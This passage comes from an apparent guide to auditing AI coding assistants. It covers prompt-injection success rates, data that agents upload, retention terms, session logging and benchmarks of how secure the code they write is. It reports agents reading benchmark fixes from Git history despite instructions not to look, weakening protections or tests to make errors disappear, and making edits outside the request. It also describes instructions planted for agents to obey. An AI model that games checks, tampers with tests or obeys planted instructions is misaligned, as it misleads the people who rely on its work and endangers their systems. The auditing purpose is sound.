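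Dividing 3 by these numbers would give upper bounds of about 0.8% and 0.1% for Fable 5.1 alone. But the requests came from only 40 scenarios, and the classifier had removed the ones that looked most like cyberattacks, so the true bounds could be much higher. The combined figure matters more to a deployer, because an attack that succeeds through the older model does the same harm.

Comparisons between cards can mislead for similar reasons. According to Digital Applied (2026), the attack success rate for Fable 5 in coding was 0.41% in Anthropic's June card and 9.70% in the September card, where Opus 4.8 provided 99% of the valid responses. The switch to the older model can't fully explain the increase, because the June rate for Opus 4.8 was only 2.09%. The attacker or other settings must have changed too.

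Gray Swan also found that some tests labelled "without thinking" in earlier cards had used thinking, because a default in the API had changed. An auditor who runs similar tests should save the full request settings and record which model answered each request. Otherwise, a later test may show a change unrelated to the assistant's security.

### Can a refusal count as a security boundary?

Vendors have made real progress. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, and said in June that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark. Fable 5.1 then improved on Fable 5's results. In tests of Opus 5 as a browser agent, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. If a planted instruction that used to work half the time now works once in a thousand attempts, far fewer developers will be harmed, and few companies could achieve as much by changing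 their own settings.

Auditors and many security researchers object to treating a model's refusal as a security boundary, because a boundary should hold no matter what the attacker writes and a refusal depends on how the model interprets a particular text. Huang and colleagues criticise the clients they tested for relying on the model's behaviour instead of sandboxes and network controls. Maloyan and Namiot advise caution about vendors' own figures and call for protection to be built into the system's design. They cite tests in which filters with reported bypass rates below 12% let through at least 78% of attacks once the attackers adapted.

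Protection by design has drawbacks too. Maloyan and Namiot describe CaMeL, a system that isolates an agent's capabilities and provides provable security, but only on 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark. A company that wants an agent to read anything and do anything can't also have a firm boundary, and may have to rely on the model's judgement alone to reduce some of the risk.

The auditors are right that a boundary should not depend on the model's resistance to hidden instructions. The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from under 3% to over 90% when Gray Swan improved its attacker, with no change to the model. The provider can also route a request to a less resistant model that the deployer did not choose. If it has no gaps, a network rule that blocks unapproved addresses works the same way whichever model answers and however persuasive the planted text is.

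The vendors' figures are useful for choosing between models and estimating how often the other controls will have to stop an attack. An auditor can give them some weight when the worst outcome is minor, such as an unwanted change on a branch that a person will review. For an agent that can publish releases, the auditor should assume that a planted instruction will eventually succeed. The tester can simulate this by making the harmful tool call directly and checking whether the harness, the sandbox or the release process stops it.

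## What does the assistant send out, and can its actions be traced?

In normal use, an assistant that relies on a provider's model sends code outside the company, because the model can only work on text it receives. An auditor needs to find out what else the assistant sends, who keeps the data, and whether the company could later reconstruct what the assistant did.

### What leaves the machine

Pye, in *What data do coding agents send, and where to?*, intercepted the traffic of seven coding agents between July and September 2025, while each added a leaderboard to a small game. Pye worked for a company that sells firewalls, and the versions are now old, but the types of data are probably much the same today:

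- Files and edits: Junie, the agent from JetBrains, sent the current file, the paths of recently viewed files and all changes made in the session. The editor Zed sent the open file and recent changes every few characters, in order to suggest completions.
- Project structure: Gemini CLI sent the project's path and file structure with each request. GitHub Copilot added the repository's name, owner and branch.
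- Terminal output: The results of commands become part of the conversation, which most of the agents resent with every request. Most of Claude Code's requests reached 200 to 300 kilobytes.
- Search indexes: If a user chooses to index a codebase, Cursor uploads it in small chunks and computes embeddings, lists of numbers that help it find related code. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, it discards the plain text after each request but may store the embeddings, file names and hashes.
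- Telemetry: This is data about how people use the program, such as timings, errors and the names of tools called. Claude Code sent almost a thousand telemetry requests in one run with default settings. Anthropic's *Data usage* states that its operational metrics contain no code or file paths.

Some of this data goes to companies the user did not knowingly choose. Pye selected a Claude model in Junie, but Junie also used an OpenAI model to summarise its steps. Cursor routes requests through its own servers even when customers supply their own API key. Even when a company gets Claude through Amazon's cloud, Claude Code's web tool sends the name of each site directly to Anthropic for a check before visiting it, unless someone turns that check off.

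Opting out of telemetry did not always stop it. With telemetry set to "off", Copilot still contacted three telemetry addresses, although the requests to two of them contained only identifying details in their headers. Pye also blocked the telemetry addresses of five agents at the network level, and all five kept working. Blocking telemetry this way would be difficult with Cursor, which used the same addresses for telemetry and its main functions.

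### Capturing the traffic

To see what an assistant sends, the auditor routes its traffic through a proxy that decrypts each request, records it and passes it on. The test machine has to trust the proxy's certificate, or the assistant will refuse the connection. A capture could go as follows:

1. The auditor creates a throwaway repository and puts a different canary secret in each place of interest: a source file, a file of passwords, a file that Git ignores, a file on the assistant's exclusion list, and an old commit.
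2. The auditor forces all of the machine's traffic through the proxy. Changing the editor's proxy setting is not enough, because Pye found that some components ignored it.
3. The assistant performs a fixed set of tasks. One of them should require no files at all, such as replying "OK".
4. The auditor repeats the tasks with each privacy setting on and off.
5. The auditor searches the captured requests for the canaries, including inside compressed archives, and records how much data went to each address.
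6. The auditor compares every flow with the vendor's documentation and asks the vendor to explain any that it doesn't mention.

cereblab's *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (2026) shows how much such a test can reveal. The author, an independent researcher, captured traffic from version 0.2.93 of Grok Build, SpaceXAI's coding agent, in July 2026. When told to reply "OK" without opening any files, the agent uploaded the entire repository as a Git bundle, a single file that contains a project and its history. The researcher rebuilt the project from the captured bundle and found the canary from a file that the agent had been told not to open. A second repository gave the same result.

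In a test with a 12-gigabyte repository, the agent sent 192 kilobytes to the model and more than 5 gigabytes to a storage service before the researcher stopped the capture. Switching off the "Improve the model" setting did not stop the uploads. The researcher found no mention of them in the installation script or the quick-start guide, but did not search all of the company's documentation.

SpaceXAI then turned the uploads off from its own servers, without changing the program on users' machines. It could presumably turn them on again the same way, so a capture that shows no uploads is evidence only for the day of the test. SpaceXAI also offered a new privacy command, but in cereblab's test the command changed what the company retained, not what the agent sent. Elon Musk, the company's CEO, promised to delete everything uploaded so far. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads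 sensitive information* (2026) points out that customers have no clear way to verify the deletion, and that nobody outside the company knows how many were affected.

Auditors can also miss data when they capture traffic. An early draft of cereblab's analysis wrongly concluded that the large uploads were failing, because the researcher had measured the traffic of one process while a separate process did the uploading. Pye could not read much of Cursor's traffic because of how Cursor encoded it. An auditor who can't decode a request can't rule out that it contains a canary.

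### Do ignore files and exclusion lists work?

A .gitignore file keeps files out of the project's Git history but leaves them on the disk, where the assistant can reach them. According to *Demystifying GitHub Copilot Security Controls* (jorgebalderas, 2025), a post on a Microsoft developer blog, Copilot leaves ignored files out of its search index by default but may still use one if the developer opens it or refers to it.

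Many assistants therefore have exclusion lists of their own, but the right file name can be hard to find. The Microsoft post tells VS Code users to create a file called .copilotignore. Defra's *Security*, guidance from the UK's environment department, tells developers to use .github/copilot-ignore. A list under the wrong name might do nothing, and the developer would get no warning.

The auditor can use the canaries from the capture to check whether excluded files reach the provider. An excluded file can get there through the file-reading tool or a shell command, both of which the configuration check already covers. It can also be sent when the developer opens it or when a completion in a neighbouring file draws on it. The auditor tries all four routes and searches the traffic for the canary. If the canary appears only after the shell command, the exclusion list works for the editor's features,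 and the company needs a sandbox rule to cover commands.

Keeping secrets out of the project folder is safer. OWASP recommends storing them in environment variables, which are values that the operating system passes to programs, or in a dedicated secret store. Environment variables are the weaker choice because an agent's commands normally inherit them.

### Secrets seen leaving

In cereblab's main test of secrets, Grok Build read a file containing a fake API key and a fake database password. Both appeared unaltered in a request to the model and in an archive prepared for upload to storage. The fake secrets did not look like real keys, so a filter that recognises common key formats might have caught a real one. Cereblab did not test whether Grok Build sent files that Git ignored.

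Deleting a password from the current code would not have protected it from this upload, because the bundle included old commits. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes a user who said they ran the agent in their home folder and watched it upload SSH keys, a password manager's database and personal photos. Nobody appears to have confirmed this report, but it describes the same kind of behaviour on a folder with more in it.

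Pye asked each agent to list the contents of the user's Amazon cloud credentials file, which was stored outside the project. Zed and Codex (in its automatic mode) did so without asking for confirmation. Junie, Claude Code and Cursor did so after the user confirmed, while Gemini CLI and Copilot refused. Because the request was explicit, the test shows what the agents could access but not how often they would read such a file unprompted.

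These results, like the credentials Apiiro found in Claude Code's saved approvals, show several ways secrets can leak, but not how often they do. A company could estimate the rate for its own staff by searching a sample of session transcripts for credentials, which would also show it which ones to replace.

### What the contract has to answer

A capture shows what the provider received. What happens to that data next depends on the contract, which depends on the account. For example, OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* says that the terms of a user's ChatGPT account also apply to data shared between that account and Codex. A developer who signs in with a personal account at work may therefore be sending company code under consumer terms.

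| Assistant | Personal plans | Business plans |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The user chooses whether Anthropic may train on the data. Anthropic keeps it for five years if so, and 30 days if not. | No training unless the customer agrees. Anthropic normally keeps data for 30 days, and Enterprise customers can arrange zero retention for some models. |
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub trains on prompts, suggestions and code snippets unless the user opts out. | No training. GitHub doesn't keep prompts from chat and completion in the editor. It keeps others for 28 days, and the coding agent's session logs for the life of the account. |
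| Cursor | With Privacy Mode off, Cursor may store code and prompts and train on them. With it on, Cursor doesn't train on them, and model providers keep only requests flagged as possible abuse. | The same terms, depending on the same setting. Models without zero retention carry a label or need an administrator's approval. |
| Codex | OpenAI may train on the content unless the user opts out. A separate setting covers training on full environments. | No training by default. |

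Copilot's terms for personal plans date from 24 April 2026, when GitHub began training on this data by default. Its retention periods come from the Microsoft post of November 2025, so a customer should confirm them. *Cursor data use privacy overview*, from ConductAtlas' archive of company policies, shows that Cursor's main terms still applied in September 2026. For Codex, the business terms and the separate setting come from OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The default for personal plans comes from *Is your coding agent uploading all your code?*, a comparison published in July by Arize, which sells monitoring for AI agents.

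Personal and business plans differ enough that some organisations forbid personal ones. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* permits personal Copilot plans on the university's code only with training disabled and prior written approval. An auditor can check compliance with such a rule by comparing the accounts signed in on developers' machines with the company's list of licences.

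#### Retention and human review

Switching models can change the data retention terms even if the customer stays on the same plan. Anthropic keeps prompts and responses for at least 30 days by default for the six models listed in its *Covered Models*, including Claude Fable 5.2, even if the customer reaches the model through another company's cloud. GitHub warned in July that Anthropic retains data when a Copilot customer uses Fable 5, although GitHub has a zero-retention agreement with Anthropic for most of its other Claude features. An administrator who enables a new model for the whole company may therefore weaken a promise the company has made to its own clients.

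Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* defends the policy as a security measure. Misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, and some of it involves credentials stolen from business customers, so a provider that discards each request immediately may not notice the pattern. Many customers in regulated industries said they couldn't use the models on those terms. Anthropic plans to let customers keep the data in their own cloud storage, where automated systems will check it and report any concerns to the customer's staff instead of Anthropic's.

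*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) described this as a reversal. But as of November, 30-day retention was still the default, and only eligible customers could have zero retention with the Fable models, for a limited time. An auditor should ask for written confirmation that names the models and the customer's organisation. Anthropic enables zero retention separately for each organisation, so a new one doesn't inherit it.

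"Zero retention" also has exceptions. It doesn't cover Anthropic's web console or managed agents, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, and Arize reports that Anthropic keeps flagged content for two years. Anthropic normally keeps other customers' data for 30 days, but if a developer agrees to share a session after a satisfaction survey, Claude Code uploads the full transcript and Anthropic keeps it for up to six months. Claude Code first removes known patterns of keys and tokens, but not source code. Organisations with zero retention never see this request, and others can disable it.

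#### Subcontractors and region

The provider's subcontractors may also receive code. Cursor's terms allow Baseten, Together AI and Fireworks to store inputs and outputs temporarily when Privacy Mode is off. In the incidents described earlier, Cursor's breach began with a key issued to Fireworks, and Together AI leaked customer prompts. In July, Fireworks also hosted the models behind Copilot's inline suggestions for free and student users, while business customers' suggestions came from Microsoft's cloud. GitHub names new subcontractors at least 30 days before they may handle customer data, so customers who read the notices have time to object.

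A company that has to keep data in one region should ask where the model runs as well as where the provider stores data. *Copilot data residency in US + EU and FedRAMP compliance now available* (2026) announces that GitHub can keep both processing and storage in the United States or the European Union. At launch in April, this option excluded Gemini models because Google did not offer regional processing for them. According to Cursor's entry in Slack's app directory, its data centre location is the United States, and its providers make limited use of servers in the UK and Japan.

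### What a useful log contains

Provider retention can help an investigation, but the company can't rely on it, especially if it has negotiated for zero retention. It needs its own record of each session, with:

- the user and the account
- the versions of the harness and the model
- the prompt
- the files, web pages and tool results that the agent read
- the commands and tool calls, with their results
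- each approval, and whether a person, a saved rule or an automatic filter gave it
- the identifier of the resulting commit

Products differ in how much of this they record centrally. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Governance APIs*, describes three data streams from Codex. Anonymous usage metrics, which contain no code, go to OpenAI. A detailed export goes to the customer's logging system, but only if the customer turns it on. Server-side logs of prompts and responses are available only to enterprise customers. Elastic, whose software can collect these logs, says they also cover tool calls and activity involving plugins, environments and access tokens.

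The enterprise logs include only sessions under the company's account. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that OpenAI therefore lets its staff log in to Codex only through its enterprise workspace. An auditor can test the same control by trying to sign in with a personal account on a work laptop.

### Tracing one change

Suppose a company uses Claude Code on a Team plan with the default logging. On 20 October, a tester discovers that the payment service no longer verifies the identity of the bank's server. The auditor tries to find out why:

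1. Git's history shows that the line changed in a commit on 3 September, and names the developer. The review record names the colleague who approved it. Neither necessarily shows that an assistant wrote the line.
2. The auditor looks for the session. Unless the developer or the tool added an identifier, the auditor has to match the time of the commit with the transcripts on the developer's laptop. Claude Code keeps these for 30 days by default, and 47 days have passed.
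3. The company asks Anthropic, whose standard retention period is also 30 days.
4. The company's network logs show that the laptop contacted Anthropic that afternoon. They don't contain the prompt, because the traffic was encrypted.

The company can't trace the change any further, so it can't tell why the agent made it. The developer may have asked for it, the agent may have been trying to get a failing test to pass, or the agent may have followed an instruction planted in a bug report. The company would respond differently to each.

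If the tester had found the problem in September, the transcript would probably have shown the request, the bug report and the edit. Some gaps would remain. The developer might have changed the code by hand after the session, or combined several sessions into one commit. The transcript is also an ordinary text file, so the developer, or an agent with the developer's access, could alter it. In *FlightRecorder*, Dick, Bliem and colleagues present a research tool that traces work with assistants in finer detail, and argue that existing research relies too heavily on telemetry.

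Codex's enterprise logs also last 30 days, so switching to it would not fix the main problem. OpenAI can't recover deleted data, so it tells customers who need the logs for longer to download them continuously. With either product, the company could copy the logs to its own storage every day and put a session identifier in each commit message. The auditor can then pick 20 merged changes at random, try to trace each one back to a request, and report how many attempts succeeded and where the others failed.

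### How much to record

A complete log is also a detailed record of how a developer works, including false starts and questions they might not ask a colleague. Harness, which sells a tool that collects data from coding agents, acknowledges that its productivity data can be attributed to individual developers, but says the tool is not general employee monitoring. If developers expect managers to read their prompts, some may switch to personal accounts that the company cannot see.

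Attackers can also steal secrets from logs. The attacker who reached Cursor's internal systems started with credentials in stored transcripts. Grafana Labs warns that its monitoring product records prompts and messages as they are, and advises customers to consider filtering sensitive data before export. Filters help, but they tend to miss passwords that don't follow a known format.

The case for logging everything is strongest for agents in a build pipeline, which may hold powerful credentials and whose logs contain little about any one employee. For agents on laptops, a company could keep two records. The first would hold versions, commands (filtered for secrets), approvals, file names and commit identifiers, and would be kept for as long as the company supports the software. The second would hold full prompts and tool results, encrypted, for perhaps 90 days, and staff could open it only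 for a recorded investigation. The long-term record doesn't need copies of files already in Git, since a file name and a commit identifier are enough to retrieve them. Bug reports and web pages can change or disappear, so the company should save the text the agent read, at least when it came from outside.

An auditor should test both the restrictions on these logs and their contents. A developer's manager should not be able to open the full transcripts without a recorded reason, and a fake secret typed into a prompt as a test should not appear in the long-term record.

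## How secure is the code it writes?

To measure how often AI code assistants write security flaws, researchers give them a fixed set of tasks and check every result. These controlled tests make products easier to compare, but the resulting code isn't used in real software. Researchers also review software that people have already merged or released, though it is often hard to tell which parts an assistant wrote.

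Many of the published figures come from companies such as Veracode, Endor Labs and DryRun Security, which sell security products and benefit if AI-written code looks unsafe.

### Working code and secure code

Code works if it passes functional tests, which check that it does what the developer asked for. It works and is secure if it also passes tests for security flaws. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, for example, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked an agent to write the password-checking function for Django, a popular framework for building websites. When an account had no usable password, the agent's version answered immediately instead of taking the usual time. The function gave the right answers, but an attacker could have timed them to find out which usernames existed.

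Endor Labs runs a public leaderboard, the Agent Security League, that publishes both measures. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports that Claude Code with the model Fable 5.1 wrote working code in 87.2% of tasks (156 of 179) and code that was both working and secure in 37.4% (67 of 179). The agent failed visibly in 23 tasks. In another 89, its code worked but contained the flaw, and a company that relied on functional tests would have accepted it.

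The gap between the two scores shows how much insecure code would get past ordinary testing. But a weak model can have a small gap because most of its code doesn't work. In the June edition of the league, Claude Code with Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19.6% for working code and 5.0% for code that was also secure. The share of working code that is secure is therefore a useful additional measure. It was 43% for Fable 5.1 and about 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

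### SusVibes and the Agent Security League

The league uses tasks from SusVibes, the benchmark that Zhao and colleagues created. They built each task from a real vulnerability in an open-source Python project:

1. They found a commit that fixed the vulnerability and added tests for it.
2. They returned to the version before the fix and removed the code for the affected feature.
3. A language model wrote a request for the feature without mentioning the vulnerability.
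4. The agent under test wrote the feature, and the researchers ran the project's functional tests and the security tests on the result.

The published benchmark has 186 tasks covering 79 types of weakness, in projects that average 236,000 lines of code. Each task averages 67 functional tests but only 3.5 security tests. A "secure" result therefore means the agent avoided a particular known flaw, but the code could still contain others.

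Zhao and colleagues tested four models in each of three harnesses. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code most often, in 57.0% of tasks. Its code both worked and was secure in only 11.8% of tasks, so about four in five of its working solutions were insecure.

The league applies the method to newer commercial products. Haynes reported these results in September 2026:

| Model | Harness | Works | Works and is secure | Share of working code that is secure |
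|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 42.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 41.5% |
| Opus 5 | Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 67.6% | 20.1% | 29.7% |
| Fable 5 | Claude Code | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32.4% |

Fable 5.1 has the highest secure score. It scored higher than Opus 5 because more of its code worked, even though a slightly smaller share of its working code was secure.

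Agents have also copied the answers. The projects' Git history contains the original fixes, and *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) reports that SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 used that history in 163 of 200 tasks. Agents often did this despite instructions not to look. Endor Labs added a check for such copying, but its *Recall, not reasoning* explains that the first version missed some cheating and made scoring errors, so it later corrected some scores again. The secure score for Codex with GPT-5.4 rose from 17.3% in April to 21.8% in June for the same run, so comparisons between scores from different editions are unreliable.

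A model may also reproduce a fix from its training data. Endor Labs removed 63 solutions for this reason, according to its *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*. The removals probably explain much of the drop in working code, from 87.2% with Fable 5.1 to 64.8% with Fable 5.2. A model can't have memorized the fix for a flaw in a company's private code, so results that include memorized solutions overstate how well it would do on such code.

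The harness affects the working and secure scores differently. In June, Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* listed GPT-5.5's working score as 84.9% in Cursor and 62.6% in Codex, and its secure score as 24.0% and 22.4%, respectively. Endor Labs' *GPT-5.5 sets a new code security record with Cursor, not Codex* concludes that the harness affects outcomes more than the model does. That seems right for getting code to work, but the secure scores differed by only about three tasks.

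In every task, a human programmer had once made a security mistake. The results therefore show how agents handle code that is easy to get wrong, and a company would probably see a lower rate of flaws in routine work such as changing the text on a button.

### Veracode's tests of models

Veracode tests models on short programming tasks, without a harness or an existing project. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) describes 80 tasks given to 11 new models. Nearly all the code compiled, but Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter but Not Safer* (2026) reports that about 44% of the results had a security flaw when the prompt contained no security guidance.

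The October 2026 edition covers 18 models and reports an average pass rate of 62%, up from 56% in the summer and about 55% in the spring (Veracode, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol scored highest, with 73%. Veracode calls this a record and gives the previous high as 68%. But Veracode (2025) reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini in November 2025, so the best score has risen by one point in a year.

The results by type of flaw, from Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, also show less progress than the headline:

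| Type of flaw | Pass rate, July 2026 | Pass rate, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

In cross-site scripting, a website displays an attacker's text in a way that makes a visitor's browser run it as code. A model can usually prevent this by choosing a safe function, which modern web frameworks often do by default. In log injection, an attacker's input reaches a log file unfiltered and can create false entries. To prevent this, the model has to follow the input through the whole program, perhaps across several functions and a database. Veracode has found a pass rate of around 12% for log injection in every edition of its report.

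Vonk could not reconcile Veracode's averages. The 18 models' scores do average 62%, but the scores for the four types of flaw average only 50.4% and those for the four programming languages 52.9%. Veracode doesn't explain the difference, though it may have weighted the tasks unevenly. The set of models also changed between July and October, so part of the increase may come from adding stronger models rather than improvement in existing ones. An auditor using these results should look up the model and language the company uses, because Java code passed only 31% of the time, against 57% to 64% for Python, C# and JavaScript.

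### Whole applications

DryRun had Claude Code, Codex and Gemini each build a browser game and a web app for tracking children's allergies, adding one feature at a time, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*. The instructions contained no security guidance. The agents submitted 30 pull requests (proposed changes to the code), and 26 of them contained at least one flaw. DryRun's scans produced 143 findings.

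The final scans found far fewer issues. The three versions of the game had eight, seven and six, and the three versions of the web app had 13, 11 and eight. The web app had nine issues before the agents started, so Codex's version ended with one fewer. DryRun used its own product for the scans, and the article doesn't mention anyone confirming the findings by attacking the applications.

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, did attempt such confirmation. "Vibe coding" means describing an application to an agent and letting it do nearly all the work. They collected 9,041 open-source projects in which at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code could be traced to AI tools by the markers those tools left. From the 984 web applications that were online, they chose 200 at random.

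Four AI auditors, made by pairing two agents with two sets of security instructions, produced 11,150 reports. After merging duplicates and checking that an agent had introduced each flaw, the researchers had 2,125 candidates. An agent then tried to trigger each one with harmless requests, and two of the researchers reviewed what remained. They confirmed 1,186 flaws, or 56% of the candidates. Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one confirmed flaw, and the researchers rated about two thirds of the flaws high or critical.

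They also traced each flaw to a cause:

| Cause | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent missed a security rule that nobody had stated | 658 | 55.5% |
| The agent designed something for a demonstration, and it went live | 174 | 14.7% |
| The agent added a protection in one place but not in others | 110 | 9.3% |
| The agent weakened a protection to make an error go away | 100 | 8.4% |
| The agent left a necessary step to the user | 72 | 6.1% |
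| The agent postponed a security task and never returned to it | 50 | 4.2% |
| The agent relied on something that doesn't exist | 13 | 1.1% |
| The user's instructions were insecure | 9 | 0.8% |

The 91% figure probably doesn't apply to a company with experienced developers and code review. Half the projects in the larger collection went from first to last commit in about eight days or less. The causes are more useful to an auditor, because reviewers can miss some of them too. In one application, the agent wrote a check for API keys and applied it to a new group of functions, but left 11 older ones unprotected. A reviewer who saw only the new code would have seen a correct check and missed the unprotected functions.

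### What pattern-matching scanners miss

Many static analysis tools search for known bad patterns, such as a call to an outdated encryption function. They are fast and work well for flaws that are visible in a few lines. They often miss flaws in authorisation, which determines what each user may do, because the flaw is a missing check.

In DryRun's test, all three agents wrote working login checks for the game's ordinary web requests, but none applied them to its WebSocket connections, which carry live data between players. They also wrote code to limit repeated requests but never connected it. A scanner that checks whether such code exists would report nothing wrong.

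Scanners also have trouble with business logic, the rules specific to one application. The game accepted scores and account balances from the player's browser, so a player could have sent inflated values. No line of that code is dangerous in itself, and detecting the flaw requires knowing that players must not set their own balances.

An auditor can test authorisation by listing every way into the application, including live connections and older functions, and trying each one first without logging in and then as a user who should not have access. To test business logic, someone who knows the product lists what users must never be able to do, and the auditor tries to do it. The company should keep these attempts as automated tests that run on every later change.

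Tools that use language models to reason about code can find some of these flaws. DryRun says its own tool found 88% of the planted vulnerabilities in a test the company ran in 2025. But these tools also raise false alarms (Deng and colleagues rejected 939 candidates), so a person still has to confirm the results.

### Packages, dependencies, tests and stray edits

Some problems are easier to find by examining what a change touches than by searching the code for flaws.

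**Invented packages.** A model sometimes tells the developer to install a package that doesn't exist. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) had 16 models write 576,000 code samples. On average, invented packages made up at least 5.2% of those recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models. When the researchers repeated a selection of prompts ten times, 43% of the invented names came up every time. An attacker can therefore find a name that models often invent and publish a malicious package under it. These models are now old, so current rates may be quite different.

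A package that exists may still have been created by an attacker, so the company should check how old it is, who publishes it and whether anyone else uses it. An agent can install a package before anyone reviews the change, so it is safer to limit agents to an internal registry of approved packages. The auditor can test this restriction by asking an agent to install a harmless package that hasn't been approved.

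**Old dependencies.** A model may suggest a package version that was common in its training data, even if researchers have since found vulnerabilities in it. Deng and colleagues list updating vulnerable dependencies among the steps that agents left to users. The auditor compares the exact versions in the project with public vulnerability records. The company should repeat this check regularly, because new flaws may be discovered in versions that passed earlier.

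**Weakened or deleted tests.** OWASP warns about agents that tamper with failing tests. The 100 flaws that came from weakening a protection to clear an error closely resemble this. In one case, a login service returned an error and the agent added a second login route with a fixed password. To check for tampering, the auditor runs the tests from before the change on the new code. If an old test fails, somebody should explain why the expected behaviour changed. The auditor can also look for tests that were removed, skipped or made easier to pass, and the company can require a named reviewer for any change to a test.

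To find edits the assistant made outside the request, the auditor takes a sample of merged changes and compares the files in each with the original request. If the request was to correct a date format, a change to the login code needs an explanation. An automatic rule can block changes to login code, permissions, dependencies or the build pipeline until a suitable person approves them. Reviewers find stray edits more easily if the company keeps changes small.

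### Tracing public vulnerabilities to AI

Vibe Security Radar, a project at Georgia Tech, looks for public vulnerabilities that AI-written code helped introduce. It starts with a vulnerability record, such as a CVE, and finds the commit that fixed the flaw. It then searches the code's history for the commit that introduced it. If that commit has a sign of an AI tool, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address, the project investigates whether the tool contributed to the flaw.

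Its count is a lower bound for several reasons. Code completion usually leaves no sign in a commit, and developers can remove the signs that agents leave. Some records don't identify the commit that fixed the flaw. Many flaws never receive a CVE, especially in private software, and others remain undiscovered. An individual attribution can still be wrong, because a co-author line shows that an assistant helped with a commit but not that it wrote the flawed line.

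The count also can't show how risky AI-written code is, because nobody knows how much of it exists. If assistants write twice as much code as last year and it is just as secure, the count should roughly double. A company can use the same method on its own software by tracing each serious flaw from the past year to the commit that introduced it. If it records which commits an assistant helped to write, it can also calculate the rate of serious flaws in those commits.

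### Is it worse than human code?

Most of the results so far can't show how AI assistants compare with human programmers on security. Deng and colleagues had no comparison group of applications written by people, and they warn against comparing their figures directly with industry statistics. SusVibes uses only tasks in which a human had introduced a vulnerability, so the human score is zero and even the weakest agent looks better. Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2023), in *Is GitHub's Copilot as bad as humans at introducing vulnerabilities in code?*, chose tasks in a similar way. Copilot reproduced the human's flaw about 33% of the time and the later fix about 25% of the time.

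Two experiments made a fairer comparison by giving the same tasks to people with and without an assistant. They reached different results:

- Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people a set of security-related tasks. Those with an assistant wrote less secure code on most of them, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure.
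- Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2023), in *Lost at C*, asked 58 students to write a shopping list program in C. Those with an assistant introduced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than the others.

The tasks may explain part of the difference, since Perry and colleagues chose ones that required security knowledge. Both experiments were small and used models from several years ago that could not run commands or test their own code.

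CodeRabbit, which sells automatic code review, compared 470 pull requests from open-source projects in 2025. It found about 1.7 times as many problems of all kinds in pull requests written with AI as in those written without it. But developers may use assistants for different kinds of work than they do unaided, and some pull requests counted as human may have involved an assistant that left no trace.

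These studies give some reason to think that assistants have made code less secure, particularly when users trust them too much, but they don't show whether this is still true of current agents. A company could compare its own assisted and human changes, matching them by project, size and type of work and not telling reviewers which are which. But if 4% of human changes and 6% of assisted ones contained a serious flaw, the company would need about 1,900 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is more than most could review by hand.

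### Do instructions and newer models narrow the gap?

Many of these tests use prompts with no security guidance, and a fair objection is that a careful company would provide some. Deng and colleagues tested this by recreating the situations in which 70 of the flaws had first appeared. They ran each one three times under eight conditions and recorded how often the same or a similar flaw came back:

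| Change from the baseline | Flaw came back |
|---|---|
| None (GPT-5.6 Terra with a short request) | 25.7% |
| Request says the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Harness has a skill with security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% |
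| Request gives detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

Two of the changes cut the rate by more than half, although the differences of one or two points may be due to chance. The detailed instructions made the results worse, apparently because the agent followed them too literally and relied less on its own judgement. The experiment covered only the chosen flaws, so it doesn't show whether an instruction caused or prevented others.

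Security guidance helped much less in SusVibes. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent which type of weakness to avoid, the share of tasks it solved with working, secure code rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, or about six more tasks. When the agent had to identify the risks itself, that share was 14.5%, but the share with working code, secure or not, fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. Zhao and colleagues used an older model than Deng and colleagues did. Many of their tasks also depended on project-specific details, whereas most of the flaws in the vibe-coded applications came from overlooking a general rule, such as checking who is making a request. Written instructions probably help more with general rules.

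Newer models have brought clearer gains on the same tasks. In the league's September results, about 30% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working code was secure, compared with 42% of GPT-6 Astra's. But progress isn't steady. Fable 5.2's code was no more secure than Fable 5.1's, and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than the cheaper Terra in the recreated situations.

A better model doesn't necessarily reduce the work of review. Haynes points out that nobody can tell which 67 of Fable 5.1's 156 working solutions are secure without checking all of them. At half an hour per solution and $100 an hour, the review would cost $7,800, compared with $672 for running the model. Endor Labs sells tools for this kind of work, but the calculation is sound if a person reads every change.

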